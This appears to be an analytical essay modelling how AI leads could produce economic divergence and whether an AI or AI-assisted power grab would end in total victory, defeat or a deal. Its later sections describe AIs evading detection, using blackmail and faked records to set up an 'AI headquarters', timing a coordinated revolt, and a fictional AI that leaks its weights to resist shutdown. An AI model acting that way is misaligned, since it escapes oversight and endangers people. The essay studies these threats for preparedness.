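|---|---|---|
| Technology (Δx) | How productive each bloc's technology makes a unit of labour | Experience from running AI at scale, and AI that speeds up AI research |
| Deployment (Δz) | How much work AI does in each economy | Better technology |
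| Hardware (Δh) | Chips, data centres and energy for running AI | Higher income |
| Capital (Δκ) | Other buildings and equipment per person | Higher productivity |

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so repeated doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold lead.

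The income gap is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

If technology and deployment together make the leader's labour ten times as productive as the follower's, the leader's income is immediately about five times the follower's, and ten times once investment has caught up. Slow investment therefore delays a growing income gap but can't prevent it as long as hardware is plentiful.

### The loop between technology and deployment

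Suppose the initial head start has ended and neither bloc is short of hardware. Two equations then determine whether the lead grows:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

The technology feedback, λx, is negative if copying shrinks a technology lead and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying. Deployment leads fade at a rate set by λz. The other two numbers connect the technology and deployment gaps: β measures how much the technology improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much use widens as the technology improves.

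A lead of any size fades if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

If the technology and deployment leads would each fade on their own, the first condition holds automatically. The second can still fail if each lead widens the other faster than they fade. The boundary βρ = λxλz is a feedback threshold, like m = 1 in the growing pool of resources.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented settings. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel", leads in technology and deployment would each fade quickly alone, but they strongly reinforce each other. The "stable gap" falls between these two. The last two columns of the table follow from Sytsma's equations, assuming investment adjusts quickly.

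| Setting | λxλz | βρ | With plentiful hardware | When hardware is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 | 0.005 | A fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in 4 years | It does so in 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 | 0.08 | A twofold lead grows to fourfold in 5 years | A fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 | 0.81 | A twofold lead grows to fourfold in 1 year | It does so in 4.5 years |

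### How a hardware shortage can slow the leader and protect it

When the leader lacks the chips or electricity to run all the AI it would like to, better technology no longer leads directly to wider use, because the leader has to buy more hardware first. The loop then depends on income. The leader spends what its AI earns on hardware, uses that hardware to run more AI, and improves the technology through the experience it gains.

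This loop is slower, but it also works against the follower. A follower that copies the leader's technology still can't run it as widely, because it has less income to spend on hardware. The follower therefore gains less experience and falls behind again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

If a hardware lead would fade despite the money spent on it, the technology lead still grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

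where μ measures how strongly an income lead adds to a hardware lead, and λh is the rate at which hardware leads fade. In the flywheel setting, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead survives the shortage. In the stable gap, the left side is 0.010 and the right side 0.015. There the shortage turns a growing lead into one that fades, though so slowly that a government might not notice.

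The model defines a shortage oddly. It compares the leader's lead in deployment with its lead in hardware, rather than comparing the amount of hardware with the amount needed. The leader can therefore be "short" even if both blocs have more chips than they can use, so the model is a poor guide to whether building more chip factories around the world would help the follower.

### What the simulations found

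Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Across the runs, the leader's head start ranged from three months to two years, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Runs with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow) |
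|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. With a hundredfold gap, by contrast, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year.

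Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had positive technology feedback, meaning that better AI helped its owner pull further ahead in AI. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two did so through the flywheel alone, because a hardware shortage soon limits a rapidly growing deployment lead. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 without it.

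### How much the results depend on the ranges

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero. With the other ranges in the report, every run with positive technology feedback moves away from equality, so about 62% of the runs had to diverge whatever values were drawn for the other parameters.

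Of the roughly 2,500 runs that should have had positive technology feedback, about 78% reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5% did, and more than half returned towards equality. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of positive feedback, but accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, compared with the average of 51% across all the runs.

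Hardware shortages account for most of the runs in which the lead faded. The ranges alone imply that without hardware shortages, the lead would have faded in only about 5% of all runs, compared with the 20–24% in which it did.

The top of the range for technology feedback also rests on a doubtful calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying, so the technology gap would widen by about 0.53 a year.

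That figure measures a difference in speed, not the strength of a feedback. If only the leader had automated its research, the gap would widen by 0.53 each year, whatever its size. In Sytsma's equation, the feedback term λx increases with the gap, so a wider gap grows faster. The two growth rates match only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. A steady speed advantage of 0.53 would still produce a hundredfold technology lead in under nine years, but the lead would stop growing once the follower had automated its research too. Treating this speed difference as feedback makes a temporary advantage look self-reinforcing.

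The model is also linear, so multiplying every gap by ten multiplies all the later gaps by ten. Whether a lead grows or fades therefore depends on whether feedback is above a threshold, and a leader that is ahead doesn't need to reach any particular size of lead. A 1% lead in everything eventually becomes a hundredfold lead if feedback is strong enough, but even an enormous lead fades if feedback is too weak. This explains why a longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how many leads faded.

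*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, also assumes that copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. In reality, that fraction may depend on the size of the gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a runaway lead could settle at a very large but finite size. Catching up could also become harder, because a follower that was far behind might no longer understand what it was trying to copy. Small leads would then fade while large ones grew, and the length of the head start could determine whether the lead lasted.

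### Can the follower stop a growing lead?

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income reaches five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its data centres. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevented within 20 years.

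| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 6.9 years without it. The last column covers only about 80 runs, and the model leaves out other countries, which might join either side.

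Sytsma concludes that self-reinforcing AI progress is hard to stop once the gap is large, but the denial policies barely reduce that feedback. Weak, medium and strong denial lower the feedback parameter λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, while its positive values run up to 0.5. If those positive values are evenly spread, the cuts turn 4%, 8% and 12% of them negative. The policies prevented similar shares of the hundredfold gaps, at 3%, 6% and 12%. This is only rough evidence, because denial also changes other parameters and runs that reach a hundredfold gap tend to have stronger feedback. Still, the low success rates mostly reflect how small Sytsma made the cuts. A follower that could steal each new model, or persuade the leader to share its research, might reduce the feedback much more.

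Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted very early, but 11.5% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weak and medium denial did worse if they began later. At a fivefold gap, tripling the strength of denial raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. A follower facing a hardware moat may therefore have good reason to wait for a stronger policy, if it can prepare one in time.

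### When does AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Measuring the technology feedback would help, since so much depends on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study a closely related question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when a single AI developer's progress would keep accelerating even if it hired no more researchers and bought no more computing power.

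Better AI can speed up research, but each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare these forces using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress keeps accelerating if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

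Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. The return to research is the growth rate of that efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Progress then explodes if the return is above one, meaning that efficiency has historically grown faster than research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly tripled each year, which would put the return at about one.

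Today's AI does only part of the research, so it also matters how much each improvement helps. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and that total research effort rose less than productivity did because it also depends on computing power.

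But this is poor evidence that the feedback was too weak. An average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, each would have added about 17%, slightly more than the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

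More capable AI can also add to the feedback by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so these economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Even without that, growth can be faster than exponential, which could be enough to leave a follower far behind.

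Even self-sustaining progress in AI research might not spread to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at tasks that computers can check, such as making code run faster, and improve much less at other work. Progress can also stop accelerating. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. A leader could then make rapid progress in AI research for a year and gain little lasting advantage in income.

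### How does sharing between laboratories change who benefits?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by treating improvements rather like infections in an epidemic. The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

where a is the potential boost that better AI gives to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and development, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. If R is below 1, its effects die away.

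Buying more chips or hiring more researchers can speed up progress without changing R. A laboratory may therefore improve quickly with R below 1, or have R above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of each development cycle also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to affect later research, the effects take at least about ten months to double, however many researchers the laboratory employs.

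If two otherwise identical laboratories share nothing, a small lead grows in relative terms when R is above 1. When R is below 1, the follower catches up because its next discoveries are easier than the leader's. R above 1 therefore corresponds to a positive λx in Sytsma's model, as long as nothing leaks. Once the follower starts copying, the gap can shrink even if R is well above 1 for both laboratories.

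The period with R above 1 may be short. In one of Burtsev's invented scenarios, R exceeds 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit of what current methods can achieve. Even so, this period helps bring human-level AI forward from 24 years away to 13. A leader could gain a lasting head start, but its lead would stop reinforcing itself after the period ended unless a new method raised the limit.

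Burtsev also models laboratories that learn from one another. This exchange can make AI progress explosive while making dominance less likely. Suppose two equal laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.9 from their own work, too low for either to sustain an acceleration alone. Each also gains 0.2 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so their joint progress accelerates. The number for the difference between them is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so any lead shrinks.

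Suppose instead that the exchange is unequal, and laboratory A gains 0.4 from B's improvements while B gains only 0.1 from A's. The joint number is still 1.1, but A's gains settle at twice the size of B's. A would therefore benefit from learning as much as it can and revealing little.

But if A shared nothing, its improvements would no longer help B produce the discoveries that A uses. Their joint reproduction number would fall to 0.9, and the acceleration would end for both. A leader whose own reproduction number was above 1 could shut out its rivals and keep accelerating.

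Burtsev's larger scenarios show a similar trade-off with three laboratories or blocs. When the laboratories are secretive, they drift apart, and the first takes 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to a much more capable system. When they share freely, that step takes 2.8 years, despite 20% less effort. The scenarios also differ in the length of the development cycle and in each laboratory's own strength, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. With intense competition between countries and only limited sharing, human-level AI arrives soonest, after 9 years, but the next step takes 4.4 years.

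## Would an AI power grab, once begun, end in total victory or total defeat?

An AI power grab would meet resistance as soon as anyone noticed it, whereas a country that pulled ahead through peaceful growth might meet little resistance until it was too late. The challenger, either an AI system or a group of people using one, would try to use each gain to make further gains, while the defenders tried to reverse those gains. The result would be close to all-or-nothing if the defenders could overwhelm a small challenger but not a large one. If their response could grow in step with the threat, or if the two sides could make a deal, the struggle might end somewhere between total victory and total defeat.

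### What would help a challenger grow, and what would stop it

An AI system that gains computing power can run more copies of itself. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the blog's author, Holden Karnofsky, considers the first AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. He estimates that its developer could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and it would be available as soon as training ended. (The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run.)

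The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly bring their number into the billions. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same chips, design weapons, or break into the computers that control existing weapons. Growth from renting hardware would probably slow, though, because hundreds of millions of new workers would push down the price of their work, and they could rent only the chips that existed.

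Physical growth would take longer. Davidson estimates that factories and robots would at first double only about once a year. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, even superhuman AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips of a new design to replace most of those in use. A challenger could therefore have a huge population of copies long before it had an army, unless it seized existing weapons.

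The main obstacle for an AI challenger is that it becomes easier to detect as it grows, and detection can lead to shutdown. Data centres need electricity and maintenance, which their owners can withhold. Governments might sabotage any AI project that seemed close to dominance, and other AI systems could help them find and fight the challenger.

Karnofsky doubts that shutdown would be enough. He expects a large population of hostile AIs to look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers safely. They might pay or blackmail people to rent property for them, or fake a company's records so that its AIs seemed to be working normally. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The headquarters would then have crossed a position threshold, after which shutdown could no longer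 destroy it.

### A model of a limited response

A simple model with invented numbers shows when such a threshold exists. Let x be the challenger's share of the contested resources, such as computing power, money and weapons.

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − 0.2x/(0.1 + x)

The first term is the challenger's growth, which is fast at first and slows as less remains to take. The second is the amount the defenders remove. They remove more from a larger challenger, but their response saturates, never reaching 0.2 per unit of time, because they have only so many investigators, engineers and soldiers.

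At a share of 5%, the challenger gains resources at a rate of 0.048 and loses them at 0.067, so it shrinks. At 30%, it gains 0.21 and loses 0.15, so it grows. The position threshold, below which the defenders eliminate the challenger, is about 13%. If the challenger starts above it, its share rises to about 77% and stops, because by then its growth has slowed enough for the defenders to match it.

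The threshold depends on the defenders' maximum capacity, which is 0.2 in the equation.

| Defenders' maximum capacity | Share the challenger needs in order to grow | Share at which it settles if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Any foothold | 95% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 13% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.35 | It always shrinks | None |

Now suppose the defenders can always remove the same fraction h of whatever the challenger holds:

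dx/dt = x(1 − x) − hx

If h is 0.5, the challenger ends up with half of the resources whether it starts with 1% or 90%. If h is 1 or more, the defenders eliminate it from any starting point. This version has a feedback threshold, at h = 1, but no position threshold, so a head start doesn't change the final result. Therefore, whether a power grab is all-or-nothing depends largely on whether the response saturates.

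Even with a saturating response, the result is all-or-nothing only in some senses. The final outcome jumps at 13%, but the challenger's victory isn't total, and the defenders can reverse it if they expand their capacity. A capacity of 0.15 can eliminate a challenger caught at 5%, but dislodging one that has settled at 77% takes more than 0.30.

The struggle can also take a long time. Suppose a small challenger would double its share every month if nobody opposed it. If it starts at 15%, just above the threshold, it needs about a year to reach 50%. If it starts at 11%, it takes about ten months to fall to 1%. During those months, either side could find new allies or invent something that moves the threshold. Secrecy matters more than speed, because a challenger that starts at 1% and grows undetected at its unopposed rate passes 13% in about four months.

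The equation assumes that the smallest challengers are the easiest to remove, which may be wrong for software that can hide. We can represent defenders who struggle to find a small challenger by changing the removal term to 0.2x²/(0.01 + x²), and they then cannot eliminate it. The challenger settles at about 7% if it starts below 20%, and at about 73% if it starts above that. The lower outcome resembles the insurgencies in Kress's review, which a government with poor information could contain but not destroy. It is neither victory nor defeat, and it could last until something weakened the defenders.

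### How limited would the response be?

Nobody has measured the capacity to respond to a rogue AI, but there are reasons to think it is low. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds much work on preventing loss of control but very little on how to respond once an AI is operating outside human control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also points to gaps in detection and early warning.

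In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups playing senior American officials. In the first half, the players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems around the world. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they could do little until they knew who was responsible. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

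That judgement fits a saturating response, but the exercise is weak evidence that a real response would saturate. Smith and colleagues set the scenario after the agents had already spread widely, so the players started above any threshold there might have been. The players thought they lacked, among other things, backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. All of these would raise the defenders' capacity, and most would take far longer than a week to build.

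*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a different exercise, in which the players did manage to unplug servers worldwide to shut down the AI. This took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to rebuild its power and that they had lost. They may have been too pessimistic. An AI on a few computers can run few copies of itself, and with the servers off it would have had little hardware to expand onto. But the world can't leave its servers off forever, and the players would have had to search for the AI while turning them back on.

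More drastic measures could harm the defenders as much as the AI. Vermeer (2025), in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. The effect on the AI would be highly uncertain because some equipment is shielded, but the pulse could wreck power grids and other infrastructure and might start a nuclear war. Vermeer found significant limitations and risks in every option. A government might therefore have a large capacity to respond in theory but hesitate to use it until the threat was obvious.

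If loss of control develops slowly, defenders may have more time than these exercises gave them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual process, in which AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions, more likely than a sudden one. Corrective measures no longer work at the top of its five-level scale, so the extra time would help defenders only if they acted at the lower levels, when each step might look too minor to justify switching off a useful system.

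### One coordinated revolt or many failed attempts

Karnofsky does not think competition between companies would prevent a takeover. He argues that if AIs are willing to cooperate with one another, whether they could take over depends on how many there are and what they control compared with humans. He compares them to the people in a country on the verge of revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up together when they see a chance to win. Most of the AIs would behave well until they saw such a chance, which would encourage people to give them more work and power.

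Karnofsky explicitly assumes this cooperation in order to ask what would follow, so his argument doesn't show that it is likely. An AI planning a revolt needs to know which others will join, and asking the wrong one could expose the plot. Widespread cooperation is more likely if the AIs share the same flaws. Suppose five companies each have a leading AI, and each AI has a 10% chance of being willing to join a revolt. If those chances are independent, three or more will be willing less than 1% of the time. If similar training has given them all the same flaw, so that they are either all willing or all unwilling, all five will be willing 10% of the time.

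AIs with conflicting goals might instead make many weak attempts. An AI that waits grows stronger, but it also gives people time to build rivals with different goals. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1% today and doubles every year. After defeating humanity, it must fight any other AIs for control. It has no competitors today, but the number of contenders grows by half each year, and each is equally likely to win. If it waits almost seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, there will be about 15 contenders, including itself. Its overall chance of taking control is then about 7%, much better than the 1% from attacking now.

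With the two growth rates swapped, waiting a year raises the AI's chance of defeating humanity to 1.5% but halves its chance of winning afterwards, so its overall chance falls to 0.75%. Its best option is to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. Slow-growing AIs would therefore be the most likely to act early. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a version that has different goals is in much the same position.

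A series of weak attempts can add up to a large risk. If 100 AIs each make an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If instead each failure leads to better security that halves the next AI's chance, the total risk is only about 2%. Early failures protect people only if defenders learn from them faster than later AIs improve.

Competing AIs might also report one another's plots, or help humans against whichever AI was closest to winning. But the states that faced Qin had similar reasons to unite against it, and mostly failed to. AIs could instead agree to share their knowledge and punish any AI that refused to join them, though each member would then have to worry that another would betray it once humanity was no longer a common enemy.

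### When would an AI take the risk?

How an attempt is likely to end depends partly on why the AI thought it was worth starting. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists five factors in that decision: how much the AI likes its best peaceful option, how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing.

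We can turn these into a rule. Let S be the value of the peaceful option, V the value of success after subtracting the AI's dislike of the steps involved, F the value of failure, and p the chance of success. An AI that maximises expected value makes the attempt if

p > (S − F) / (V − F)

The table uses invented values.

| The AI's situation | S | V | F | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
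| Failure means deletion | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Failure costs it little | 50 | 100 | 40 | 17% |
| It strongly dislikes lying and killing | 50 | 70 | 0 | 71% |
| It is happy with its peaceful option | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| It will probably lose everything anyway | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5% |

If failure means deletion, an AI has good reason to wait until it is likely to win. Waiting is even more attractive if the response saturates, because a small increase in power near the threshold then greatly improves the AI's prospects. The defenders might see no open attempt until the AI was above the threshold. A patient and well-informed AI would therefore tend to win the conflicts it started. An AI that expected to lose everything anyway would have less reason to wait, so it would tend to fail.

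Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI assumes a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore what would happen if it failed. If it disliked one method, it could choose another, so even a slight preference for being in control would lead it to act. When success is less certain or fewer methods would work, all five factors matter. Developers can then reduce the danger by giving an AI fewer opportunities and better motives, without having to make it perfectly trustworthy.

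Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, partly because somewhat weaker AIs would help guard against it. But he expects that avoiding dependence on those weaker AIs will be much harder. If they joined the stronger AI, or each rebelled separately, humans could still lose control. An AI that would not act alone might also join an alliance. Suppose its peaceful option is worth 20 and failure is worth nothing. A 15% chance of taking everything, worth 100, has an expected value of only 15, so it would not act alone. A 60% chance of a prize worth 40 as part of an alliance has an expected value of 24, so it would join if it trusted its partners to share.

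After the AI's first open move, peace may no longer be an option. If surrender also means deletion, the AI should keep fighting however small its chance of winning. That would make the conflict all-or-nothing, even if it didn't start that way. If the defenders credibly offered terms worth 20 to an AI that valued victory at 100, it would surrender once its chance of winning fell below 20%. But the offer would also make failure less bad for the AI, so an AI that expected those terms after any failed attempt would need only a 37.5% chance of success to begin, rather than 50%.

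A takeover doesn't have to begin as an attempt to take over. Carlsmith notes that an AI might first seek only a little more freedom or computing power, or better odds of survival. After enough of these steps, it might be close to the threshold without ever having planned a war.

### Why the struggle might end in a deal

In the AI Futures Project scenario, set in 2027 and 2028, an American AI called Agent-4 has goals its developers did not intend. It helps Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then allies with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. After the United States orders its shutdown, Agent-4 releases its weights on the internet and offers its services to other governments. More than a dozen start running it, and it gains control of some of their weapons.

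Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Waiting would lower it, because the United States is using its much larger supply of computing power to improve a rival AI, Elara-3, which does share its developers' goals. After failing to provoke a world war, the two AIs propose a deal. Deep-2 would get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 would look after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and humans would keep the Earth.

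The two AIs have only a 10% chance of victory, but they get 75% of space because they have a strong bargaining position. They want as much of space as possible and are less afraid of destruction than people are. If we ignore the damage that a war would do, the deal is better for the American side only if it values a quarter of space more than 90% as much as all of it. That could be true for people, who might have little use for the rest. A war could also kill a great many of them even if they won.

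The deal also needs enforcement, because Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to break it. The AIs design a new system to enforce it and plan to run that system on most of the world's AI chips. Until enough suitable chips exist, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, and inspectors search for hidden data centres. Without enforcement of some kind, the weaker side would face the same problem as a state that gives up a hill protecting its capital.

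The scenario shows that a power grab could end in a division of resources, but not that this is the most likely ending. Its main author thought the deal could plausibly either succeed or collapse, and chose success largely because its consequences were easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

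An AI with no use for total victory might also stop short of it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses humans might suffer. AIs could dominate people by wrongfully controlling what they do, leave them unable to build good lives, for example by taking the resources they need, or exclude humanity from decisions about the future of civilisation. People could be excluded from those decisions and still live well on Earth while AIs settled the rest of the galaxy.

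An AI that wants to give good advice on a share trade within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation, while one that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, has far more reason to take everything and to treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have such far-reaching goals.

Force may not be the best method even for an ambitious AI. Humans would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled, and in a world with several powerful AIs, some others might side with the humans. The AI could get the same labour through trade, with less risk. Bales also points out that controlling people is most useful to an AI in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their work or fears their resistance. Beyond that zone, it might have no reason to control humans. This is only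 partly reassuring, because an AI with unlimited ambitions could still take the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

Humans could perhaps protect a share of these resources with weapons that would survive an attack. An AI might then decide that the Earth wasn't worth the retaliation, especially if it could have most of the galaxy instead. The challenger in the model of a limited response also took less than everything, but the defenders had to keep fighting to hold their 23%, while Bales's version of deterrence would only require them to be able to fight.

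### When people use AI to seize power

A president, general or company director who used AI to seize power might already have legal authority over soldiers, police or data centres, an advantage that a rogue AI would lack. Their first steps could therefore look like ordinary orders. The defenders would have to detect the power grab and agree that it was one, and some of them might work for the person responsible.

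People who attempt a coup usually depend on many others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the organisers of a coup in Moscow held the Soviet president captive, but it collapsed within three days after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament building. In Spain in July 1936, rebel officers took a large part of the country but failed in Madrid and Barcelona. Neither side could defeat the other quickly, and the rebels won completely only after almost three years of war. So an attempt can fail at once, or it can partly succeed and still lead to total victory years later.

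A small group that used machines as soldiers and officials would need the cooperation of fewer people and would have less to fear from shifting loyalties. But if the machines had goals of their own, the group might seize the country and then lose control of it to them.

People may also be easier to bargain with than an AI, because most want to survive and can accept exile or an amnesty. But a leader who expects prison or execution after giving up power has the same reason to fight on as an AI that expects deletion.

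According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, defences that could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work against a rogue state or a single company that used one. They would offer much less protection against the people who ran them. A government that controlled the monitoring systems, the cyber defences and the power to shut down data centres could exempt its own AIs, and then use the same tools to disable everyone else's. Defences that kept other challengers from gaining a decisive advantage would help that government gain one, unless courts, rival agencies or other countries controlled part of the system.
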